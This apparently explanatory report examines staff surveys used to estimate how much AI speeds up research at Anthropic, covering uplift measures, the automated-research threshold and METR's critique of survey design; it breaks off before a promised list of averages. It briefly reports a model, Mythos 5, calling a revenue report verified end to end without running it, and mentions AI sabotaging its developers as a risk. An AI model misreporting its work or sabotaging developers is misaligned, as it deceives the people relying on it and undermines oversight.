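# Staff surveys as a measure of how much AI speeds up research inside AI labs

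## What research uplift is, and why labs ask their staff about it

Research uplift is the ratio of what a researcher or research organization achieves with AI to what they would achieve without it. An uplift of 2x means they achieve twice as much. Uplift matters most at the companies that build the most capable AI models, because their researchers and engineers use those models to write code, run experiments and find faults in the next models. One way to estimate uplift is to ask these employees how much the models help them. Most of the published answers come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

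Outsiders have few other ways to find out. The models are often internal ones, which a company's staff use before the public gets them, if the public gets them at all. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had no plans to release to the public. By the autumn its staff had stronger models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks that year studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR traced much of the speed-up it saw to three unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October.

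METR could look inside Anthropic because the company invited it. Other researchers cannot repeat the assessment, and they can check only part of it. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also conceded that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

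### Why the figure matters

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time left to prepare for more capable systems. Securing a company's models against theft, learning to monitor AI agents and testing whether a model behaves as its developers intend all take calendar time. If people expect two years between one level of capability and the next, and the pace doubles, they will have only one year to prepare. McCandlish also wrote in his post that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow.

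Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, treats automated AI research as a danger partly because it affects every other risk the policy covers. Faster research could, for example, give AI systems the ability to help build biological weapons or sabotage their own developers before anyone has defences ready.

An uplift figure is also evidence of how capable the models already are. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about 4x from a staff survey. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, responded in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He doubted the figure on its most demanding reading, but wrote that if he came to believe it, he would move his median forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI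 company's programming, from four years away to about 1.3. Almost all of that shift would come from learning that AI was already more advanced than he thought, and little from expecting faster progress in future.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for automated research, and meeting either of two conditions is enough to cross it.

- **Substitution.** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for its entire set of research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
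- **Dramatic acceleration.** AI progress speeds up dramatically, for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research. Anthropic must observe or expect double the rate of progress in overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or better productivity in general, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

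The second condition has two baselines: the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years would bring 81-fold growth, so doubling the pace means achieving that in one year. In its system cards, Anthropic shortens this to a "sustained, AI-attributable 2×" acceleration.

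According to a footnote in the policy, doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so staff could be twice as productive while the progress multiplier (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole) stayed well under 2x.

The wording of the first condition has changed. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold into two levels, and the first was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, which is a much lower bar than replacing the whole research staff.

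Anthropic's duty to report on these conditions goes beyond its own promise to do so. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, applies the same threshold under the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how Anthropic meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic concluded in the card that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition.

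Ten weeks later the answer had changed. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing of November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects. Meanwhile, METR had reviewed the company's August figures. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already met the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

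Experts with access to internal data can disagree about a factor of two, which is a reason to be careful about what goes into the estimate. A researcher who works with a model every day can report on the first condition fairly directly. For the second, they can report only how much the model helps them, and even that has several meanings.

### What "productivity uplift" can mean

Suppose an engineer says that AI makes her 4x more productive. Greenblatt separates four quantities that she, or her employer, might have in mind:

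- **Serial labor acceleration.** Imagine that everyone at the company could work X times faster, in meetings and in thinking as much as in coding, but had to do without AI (or with only the AI of 2020). The serial labor acceleration is the X at which the company would be exactly as productive as it now is with AI. Some authors, among them Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, call this researcher uplift.
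- **Parallel labor acceleration.** Here the company grows to X times its size instead. The new people have the same mix of skills and the same knowledge of the company as the present staff, and again nobody has AI. Which X would be as good as the present situation?
- **Current work acceleration.** Take all the work that the company did last week. How many times longer would the same work have taken without AI?
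- **Share of work done by AI.** The fraction of code lines that AI wrote is one example.

The same number means very different things in these four places. Greenblatt considers a parallel acceleration of X much less useful than a serial one. Extra people have to coordinate, and they can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each step depends on the last. A faster researcher finishes the whole chain sooner.

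The share of work done by AI is the hardest of the four to convert into anything else. If AI does 90% of the work, people do a tenth of it, but they are not necessarily ten times as productive. Someone has to learn enough about a problem to hand it to the AI, and it is unclear whether that time counts toward the human share of the work or the AI's. The 90% may also consist of the easy parts. Greenblatt thinks AI doing 90% of the work can be worth far less than a 10x serial acceleration, depending on how one counts.

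To estimate the pace of progress, researchers need to know serial labor acceleration, because it treats AI as equivalent to a faster workforce. But this is hard to picture, since nobody has worked at a company that had no AI but where everyone worked three times as fast. Current work acceleration is much easier to picture, because people remember what they did last week and can guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR's researchers suspect that survey respondents tend to report current work acceleration, however the question is worded.

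### Speeding up the old week

These readings can give different numbers for the same working week. Before AI, say, a researcher spent 20 of her 40 hours coding and the other 20 on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. AI now makes her coding 4x faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The same coding takes 5 hours, so she finishes the old week's work in 25 hours. Her overall speedup is 40/25, or 1.6x, compared with 4x for coding alone.

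Even if coding took no time, the old week's work would still take 20 hours, so the gain could not exceed 2x. A larger figure from this researcher would mean that AI also helps with her other work, or that she no longer does the same work.

The second is almost certainly true, since she now has 15 spare hours. METR's (2026) note on task substitution, the shift of working time towards tasks that AI makes quick, distinguishes three kinds of uplift. The uplift on old tasks is the 1.6x just calculated. The uplift on new tasks, meaning the tasks a person chooses once AI is available, is speed uplift, the individual's version of Greenblatt's current work acceleration. Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it, when she chooses her tasks freely in both cases.

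If she goes back to spending half her 40 hours on coding, she now produces in those 20 hours what used to take 80, so the week's work would have taken 80 + 20 = 100 hours without AI. Calculating the increase in value requires an assumption about what her output is worth. METR's illustration multiplies the amount of code by the amount of other output and takes the square root, so that a lot of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. With four times the code and the same amount of everything else, the value of her output rises by a factor of √4, or 2.

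| Measure | Calculation for this week | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 40 hours / 25 hours | 1.6x |
| Value uplift | √(4 × 1) | 2x |
| Speed uplift (new tasks) | 100 hours / 40 hours | 2.5x |

METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift lies between the other two. The old-task figure is too low because it leaves out the gain from moving her time to where AI helps most. The new-task figure is too high because it is calculated as if, without AI, she would still try to do a list of tasks that only makes sense with it. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. The prices of last year's shopping basket and this year's give two different inflation rates, and the true change in what a household can afford lies between them.

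The gap between the measures widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not at others. In METR's example, an engineer divides the day between documents and code changes. When AI doubles the speed of the code changes, the lowest and highest measures are 1.33x and 1.5x, close enough that the choice of measure hardly matters. With a fivefold speed-up, they are 1.67x and 3x, and the square-root formula gives a value uplift of 2.24x.

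### The small website

A case from METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 goes much further. An academic uses AI to build a small website, a job that would have taken 30 times as long without it. METR supposes that the site takes 4 hours, about a tenth of the working week, and that AI does nothing for the other nine tenths. The speed uplift for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x.

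The academic did 36 hours of ordinary work and built a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, which adds up to 156 hours of work in a 40-hour week. The academic could truthfully report that last week's work would have taken nearly four times as long by hand, even though the research is hardly further along.

The academic didn't build a website when it would have taken 120 hours, but did when it took 4, so the site was presumably worth between 4 and 120 hours of their ordinary work. If it was worth 6 hours, they got 42 hours' worth of work out of a 40-hour week, a value uplift of 1.05x.

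METR calls this a "Cadillac task", one that a person takes on only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, that the time saved can exceed the gain in value by any factor if someone did almost none of a task before AI and does a lot of it now. One of them gives himself as an example. He began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut months of work to minutes. This felt like an enormous gain in productivity, but he had written essentially no such apps before, which suggests he had never thought them worth much effort.

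Research organizations produce these tasks too. Kwa lists some from METR: a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, a web interface for watching long-running AI agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistical methods for one sanity check. In a February analysis of work with coding agents, METR (2026) similarly cautions that even where AI cuts the time for assisted tasks tenfold, people probably do not create ten times the value.

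Speed does not always overstate value. The ordering of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. But they may use AI because it is fun or because they are still learning what it can do, and METR grants that such effects could reverse the order. A speed question also does not capture cases where AI makes a more valuable kind of work possible. Still, staff who can hand a whole software project to an agent in an afternoon are more likely to answer too high than too low.

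### What a survey has to offer

The case for surveys rests largely on the weaknesses of the alternatives. METR compares surveys with three other methods. Benchmarks (standardized tests) are easy to repeat, but they cover a narrow slice of work, usually the part that is easy to grade, and tend to overstate the models' abilities. Controlled trials, which randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, are careful but very expensive, and they may become more so because the tasks done without AI take longer and longer by comparison. Records of everyday AI use are plentiful, but people choose when to use AI, which biases the data. Surveys cost little, cover many kinds of work at once and are straightforward to run inside a company.

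*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes staff surveys as one metric because they need only a few simple questions at regular intervals. Its sample questions show how easily one questionnaire can mix several quantities. One asks about speed, as the percentage speed-up on a task. Another asks how many hours a week AI saves, to which the academic with the website could truthfully answer 116. A third asks how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, which is closer to Anthropic's substitution condition. A fourth asks how much AI tools will speed up AI progress over the next six months, which is a forecast of the progress multiplier. The paper also proposes using the answers to compare teams, for instance to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up the training of new models.

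A company can also survey its staff about a model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Greenblatt considers the views of employees, managers and leadership one of the best available ways to assess uplift, especially for models that the public cannot use. In the September system card, Anthropic said the most significant factor in its judgement that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its staff was their extensive day-to-day use of the model before release. A survey records such impressions as answers that others can count and compare with those about the previous model.

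Much of the other evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over. According to Zinner, Anthropic acknowledged in its November filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But staff who start using a new model have some idea within a week of whether it helps, though they may be wrong about how much.

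Surveys can also cover work for which no test exists. When METR examined Mythos 5.1 before its release, it found the model strongest on tasks with a clear score and plenty of feedback. It suspected that much of AI research instead offers sparse, expensive feedback and depends on foresight and on judging which experiments should get computing power. A researcher who spent last week deciding between two training runs can at least report whether the model helped.

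## Surveys that ask whether a model could replace a junior researcher

A replacement survey asks staff whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. For about a year, until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold, named AI R&D-4, for models that could do such a job. If a model crossed it, the company had to secure the model against theft and make a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

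The question is hard to answer mainly because respondents must decide what counts as replacement. A model may finish a week of coding in a day and still need someone to tell it what to code.

### From automated tests to staff opinion

In September 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked seven researchers who had used early versions of the model whether it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. None thought it could. Anthropic also had automated tests to rule out this ability. They used tasks that an entry-level researcher should be able to do, so a model that failed most of them could not replace one.

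By the end of that year, the models had stopped failing the tests. One set of tests uses research tasks similar to the work of Anthropic's staff, including scaled-down versions of their past projects. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out that a model had reached the threshold. Anthropic reported 0.604 for Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026. In another test, Opus 4.6 made the training of a small language model 34 times faster. Anthropic had set the bar at a fourfold speedup.

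Passing these exercises is much weaker evidence than failing them, because they are short and well specified, unlike a junior researcher's job. Anthropic therefore treated its task-based tests as saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to rule anything out. When it introduced a fuller staff survey for Opus 4.5, it had already suggested that a properly representative set of tasks might take more resources and work less well than measuring what AI did inside the company.

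For that survey, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, most of them from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and taking notes on its strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic then asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher.

Anthropic decided in advance to count the survey as a "no" if fewer than half of the participants believed in complete automation and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below 3x. This rule was lenient, because eight of the 18 expert users could have called the model a full replacement for a junior colleague and the result could still have been a "no". The leniency did not affect the result. None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two described it as a near-complete replacement, with serious caveats. The median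 estimated gain was 2x.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Three months later, the results were more mixed. Anthropic surveyed staff beyond its heaviest users about Opus 4.6 and got 16 responses. It asked whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an L4, the company's entry-level grade, in the respondent's own field. Two people thought it already could. Three thought it likely after three months of work on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The other eleven thought it unlikely even then.

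Almost a third of the sample had given an answer that pointed towards the threshold. Some of these five people seemed to contradict themselves, because they had also written, for instance, that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It expected such judgements to become much more ambiguous in future.

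Anthropic summarized this result in one sentence of its Risk Report, a general account of the dangers its models pose, published the same month: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." That was not quite true. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up. Anthropic had told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to report that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

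The written comments help explain why people disagreed. Several respondents told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and, with some hand-holding, sometimes completed a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day. They said it was held back by a poor grasp of context and a lack of suitable tools, which they thought would take significant effort to fix. Someone with this view could answer "unlikely" because they doubted that Anthropic's engineers would build the tools in three months, so their answer would depend as much on the engineers as on the model.

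Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous, but he called the evidence flimsy in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). He objected that an internal poll was standing in for exhausted benchmarks, that only 11 of 16 respondents gave the reassuring answer at first, and that groupthink and professional pressure could obviously have affected the answers.

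### Eighteen answers about Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a new policy whose condition on AI replacing staff now concerned the company's entire research staff. The survey for the model still asked about an entry-level job. Of 18 respondents, one thought Anthropic already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more saw a 50% chance of one after three months of work on scaffolding.

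This time Anthropic did not follow up with respondents. It wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for the previous model. It considered the results consistent with Mythos Preview not being able to replace a junior researcher, and with the model not putting the company on course to make two years of progress in one. Respondents said the model was weak in areas such as managing vague week-long tasks, understanding the organization's priorities, and checking its own work.

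Five of 16 answers about Opus 4.6 were worrying, as were five of 18 about Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap, and its staff presumably noticed the improvement. Perhaps the model did not improve in the abilities that separate a model from an employee. The answers may also be too coarse, and the samples too small, to show an improvement of this size. Ten worrying answers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

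Anthropic relied less on the survey than it had in February. Its main stated reason was that its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work and the model did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones.

### A unanimous "unlikely"

METR examined the February Risk Report several months before the August figures, with access to the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much each threatened the report's conclusion, and rated none of them critical.

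METR did rate one problem with the answer options as significant. The lowest available answer to the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who thought the idea absurd had to choose the same answer as people who thought it almost as likely as not.

Suppose 16 people each believe there is a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. All 16 tick "unlikely", and their employer can truthfully report that none of them thinks this is likely. The three imaginary groups below would all produce the same survey result.

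| What the 16 respondents believe | Answers of "unlikely" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each thinks 40% | 16 of 16 | 40% |
| Eight think 45%, eight think 5% | 16 of 16 | 25% |
| Each thinks 0.5% | 16 of 16 | 0.5% |

Anthropic used the survey to support a claim that the risk was very low. Only the last group comes close to supporting that claim, and the answers don't show which group Anthropic surveyed.

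The problem is worst for the people Anthropic contacted again. Someone who first answers "likely" and then becomes more pessimistic on reflection may well settle at 30% or 40%. In the final count, this person is counted the same way as a colleague who never took the idea seriously.

The Mythos Preview results show how much uncertainty this leaves. If the answer options had not changed since February, the 13 people who gave neither of the worrying answers could have put the probability anywhere from 0% to just under 50%. If we count the other five as one person at 100% and four at 50%, the average across all 18 is between 17% and 53%. A survey that leaves such a wide range is weak evidence for a safety decision. The range also doesn't estimate the risk of crossing Anthropic's threshold, since replacing one junior researcher is much easier than replacing the whole research staff.

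METR suggested that Anthropic add an option to its survey such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or let respondents enter any percentage. Percentages would also let Anthropic report the highest answers, which may matter more than the average if one person has found a way to use the model that nobody else has tried.

METR was less concerned about the sample size, which it rated a minor issue. Still, even if all 16 answers were sincere and unprompted, a result of zero out of 16 can't rule out substantial disagreement among the technical staff. If 17% of them, or about one in six, believed that the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). METR recommended surveying more people and describing what access they had to the model and for how long.

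### Leading questions and selective follow-up

Respondents to the February survey could see from the first page that their answers mattered to the decision. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the safety level under discussion, and a bold line at the start described it as one of the main inputs. The most important question was in a table about the capabilities of an entry-level employee "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

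METR did not object to telling people what a survey is for, but thought it plausible that the title and opening line made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule out ASL-4. The table's label is harder to defend because its wording presupposes that important capabilities will be missing and prompts respondents to name them. Someone who expects nothing to be missing has to dispute that premise before answering. METR recommended neutral wording but again considered the issue minor.

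These features make staff more likely to understate what the model can do. Other errors may lead them to overstate it. Based on its controlled trials, METR doubted that people accurately judge how much AI affects their work, and it rated Anthropic's reliance on such judgements a significant issue. It was especially sceptical that staff who have barely used a model can judge the most it could do with better tools. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out.

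METR also worried that an employee might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up direct message than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It called this a minor issue too.

Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers distorts the count even if every conversation is neutral. Suppose 5 of 16 respondents think replacement is likely, 11 do not, and one person in five misreads the question. One of the five answers "unlikely" by mistake, and about two of the eleven answer "likely" by mistake, so the survey records six "likely" answers. The company calls those six people, discovers the two mistakes, and correctly reduces the count to four. It never calls the person who answered "unlikely" by mistake, so the final count is below the true five.

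Anthropic had a good reason to call, since a respondent who thinks a model can replace a junior researcher but can't handle a week-long task has probably misunderstood something. The same check should apply to someone who answers "unlikely" while reporting that the model does a junior's weekly work in a day. With only 16 respondents, the company could have called everyone.

This also weakens the remark in the Mythos Preview card that a clarifying dialogue would probably have lowered the numbers. The only evidence Anthropic gave was the previous round, in which it contacted nobody who had answered "unlikely", so those numbers could only fall or stay the same. Publishing the raw answers, as Anthropic did in April, at least lets readers decide how much to discount them.

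### Acceleration without replacement

Even a perfectly run replacement survey leaves out much of what makes automated research dangerous. METR argued that a company's progress could speed up massively without full automation of its research, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people kept control of the overall direction. METR considered this omission significant because Anthropic had inferred low risk from the absence of full automation.

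Anthropic answered a version of this objection in the Mythos Preview card. It granted that a model might greatly accelerate research through narrow abilities without being able to replace most researchers, but considered this unlikely by default. Anthropic thought that, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models, doubling the pace would require either AI broad enough to fill at least many senior roles or AI with extreme and consistently useful skills in areas central to AI research. It expected such skills to be obvious to its staff.

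The argument is reasonable, but it depends on people recognizing an acceleration while it happens. The replacement question does little to help them do that, because it is about one junior researcher's job, not the pace of research. It is still useful for the policy's condition on substitution, since a model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't substitute for the entire research staff.

The February report also used 16 people's answers about jobs at an AI company to support a conclusion about research in any domain. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in every field where fast progress could be dangerous. METR thought AI research would likely be automated early, but it wanted an explicit argument for this, preferably with evidence comparing the fields, and rated the gap significant.

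### METR's verdict and the expected correction

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and considered the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research very low. It based this view largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and other internal data, which METR found meaningful but insufficient. METR would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had needed to rely on the original report alone.

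METR wrote two versions of its review because of the missing answer. In the original, it treated the problem as a significant issue because, as its summary put it, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped this objection from the updated version on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the report. It also dropped a complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when reporting the result. Respondents had judged whether modest improvements to scaffolding would be enough, so the omission made their doubts sound slightly stronger than they were.

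METR completed both versions of its review before seeing a corrected report, so they describe changes it expected Anthropic to make but had not verified. It recommended that readers use the original version and promised to publish another review if changes in the revised report materially affected its opinion.

The review was less independent than a journal's or an auditor's would be. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic redact sensitive material and, during this pilot, veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wants to drop the general veto in future and keep only the review for redactions. The review was published with its criticism intact, which speaks well of both organizations, but this doesn't show whether a harsher verdict would have been published too.

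### Judgement without a count

For Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were weaker than Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on its earlier judgement about that model. It had to make a new judgement in June 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 advanced its frontier. Anthropic based this judgement on its findings that in extensive daily use the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, and that the company's pace had not shown a sustained doubling it could attribute to AI. It did not cite a replacement survey for either finding.

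Instead, it supported its view on substitution with mistakes that it thought no competent researcher would make, drawn from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In one, an employee asked Mythos 5 to rebuild a revenue report. The model described the result as verified end to end without running it, and it failed as soon as the employee tried it. Examples like this show what a model still gets wrong, but not how often it does a junior researcher's work well or whether three months of better tools would remove the problem.

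Staff opinion still matters in this approach, but it is harder to examine. In April, Anthropic described the finding on substitution as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It conceded that the basis for such a judgement is hard to explain to others. The February survey was small, badly worded and selectively corrected, but METR could establish this because there was a questionnaire to read and answers to check against the published claim.

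## Surveys that ask how much more staff produce

An output survey asks staff how much more they produce with AI than they would without it. Respondents don't have to decide what counts as replacing a colleague, but they must still imagine their own work without AI, and their answers depend on which work they have in mind.

Anthropic has published results from at least four such surveys. The dates below for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are those of the system cards where Anthropic reported the results.

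| Date | Model | Respondents | Published result | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 132 engineers and researchers | average of 50% more | 1.5x |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 technical staff, mostly heavy users | median of 2x | 2x |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | median of 100% more, mean of 152% more | 2x and 2.52x |
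| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | about 4x | 4x |

The reported multiplier on staff output rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months. Better models presumably explain much of this rise, but the surveys also differed in their questions, respondents and type of average.

### August 2025: half as much again

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code. Of the 132 survey responses, 68 came through posts in the company's Slack channels. The other 64 came from direct messages to 207 people, five to ten from each of 20 teams. Anthropic acknowledged that people with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to respond.

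Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the study, asked, "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Respondents could answer that they got less done, that nothing significant had changed, or that they got more done in the same time. They reported gains in bands of 20 percentage points, with a top option of more than 100%.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done. Fourteen percent chose the top band for gains in output. People who used Claude for more of their work tended to report larger gains.

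The top band has no upper limit, so someone who produced slightly more than twice as much gave the same answer as someone who produced eight times as much. The average therefore depends on the number the analyst assigns to this band. Counting the 14% of respondents in it as 300% more productive instead of 110% would raise the average by about 27 percentage points (0.14 × 190). Respondents also had no way to answer 4x, which makes the result hard to compare with the March 2026 poll.

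Anthropic asked the same people to recall their work from 12 months earlier. They reported using AI in 28% of it and getting 20% more done. Anthropic described this as a more than twofold increase in both measures within a year. The gain did rise from 20% to 50%, but output compared with no AI rose by only a quarter, from 1.2x to 1.5x. Anthropic also noted that memory may have distorted the earlier figure.

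The two questions also differed slightly, since the one about the previous year covered "Claude/other AI tools" and the one about the present covered only Claude. The form did not specify what to compare Claude with. An engineer who would switch to a rival's model if she lost Claude could reasonably report a small gain from Claude, even if AI as a whole doubled her output. Others may have compared Claude with no AI at all.

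The survey was not anonymous. The form first asked for the respondent's name, and everyone who answered worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic warned that respondents might have exaggerated Claude's benefits for this reason.

### More work, including work nobody would have done

The survey also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each type of task and the amount they produced. For almost every type, respondents reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more, so the reported productivity gain was mostly extra output.

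The answers about time varied widely. Some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written. Others spent longer for better reasons, such as testing more thoroughly or persisting with a task they would once have abandoned.

Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This new work included interactive dashboards, documentation, and experiments too tedious to run by hand. If 59% of all work involves Claude, then new work makes up about 16% of the total. If a researcher's output rises from 100 units to 150, about 24 of the 50 extra units are new work, and her output of everything else has risen by only 26%.

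The calculation multiplies averages of answers given in ranges and treats a share of work as a share of output, so it shows only the rough size of the effect. The new work also has some value. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as fixes for small annoyances, such as badly structured code, and suggested that these might save time later. One researcher had many copies of Claude explore different approaches to the same problem, which could be worth far more than another dashboard. A survey that counts all extra output equally can't distinguish that kind of exploration from a dashboard.

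### 152% more is 2.52 times as much

The 16 people who answered the replacement survey about Claude Opus 4.6 also estimated their productivity gains. Anthropic reported a range from 30% to 700%, a mean of 152% and a median of 100%.

These are percentages of additional output, so a gain of 100% means twice the output and a gain of 700% means eight times. A mean gain of 152% is therefore 2.52 times the output. Misreading it as 1.52x would make Opus 4.6 seem hardly more useful than the models of the previous August, when staff reported a gain of 50%, or 1.5x.

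With so few respondents, one person can have a large effect on the mean. The mean across 16 people was 152%, but it would be about 115% without one answer of 700%. The published figures don't show whether that person really was eight times as productive or was thinking of a single task that went unusually well.

The median, which is less sensitive to extreme answers, was 2x for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The newer model may still have brought an improvement, because most of the respondents in November were among the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the February survey reached beyond that group. If heavy users gain more from any model, the same median in a broader group would indicate an improvement. With 18 and 16 respondents, the match could also be due to chance.

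### Two accounts of the March 2026 poll

Anthropic first described the Mythos Preview poll in the model's April 2026 system card. Anthropic asked technical staff about the productivity uplift they experienced "relative to zero AI assistance". The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was around 4x. Anthropic did not publish the full question or the number of respondents.

The second account appeared in June in *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how AI is speeding up the company's own work. They write that 130 people from across Anthropic's research teams answered the poll in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless."

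In April, Anthropic treated the answers as uplift "on individual tasks", but in June it described them as output on whole kinds of projects. The second claim is much stronger, because a researcher may complete one task four times faster while her project still waits for computing power, a colleague's decision or the result of an experiment.

Anthropic also used the figure to support different arguments. In the April card, it argued that a recent acceleration in its models' capabilities did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress, partly because it estimated that even a 4x productivity gain would speed up overall progress by less than 2x. In the June essay, it cited the same 4x, along with an eightfold rise in the code that a typical engineer merged per day, as evidence that AI was already accelerating AI development. Both arguments can be correct, but the essay gave readers more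 reason than the card did to think of 4x as a large number.

The phrase "would have been working on regardless" should exclude tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick. The essay describes one such task. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the job took a month, and the engineer compared that with doing it by hand, they would answer 48x. But Anthropic presented this as work that would not have happened without Claude.

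A researcher who followed the wording would leave those fixes out. But the phrase refers to *kinds* of projects, so she could still count some extra work. If she would have run 10 experiments by hand and now runs 40, she is still working on the same kind of project. She could truthfully answer 4x, even if she learned little from the last 30.

Anthropic conceded in a footnote that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such subtleties, or about how to correct for their own biases. It also cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Both caveats make it doubtful that the careful wording worked.

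### Why the choice of average matters

Answers to an output survey usually range widely, so different averages can give very different results. Suppose five researchers report uplifts of 1.3x, 1.5x, 2x, 4x and 8x. All four averages below are legitimate summaries of these answers, but each estimates something different.

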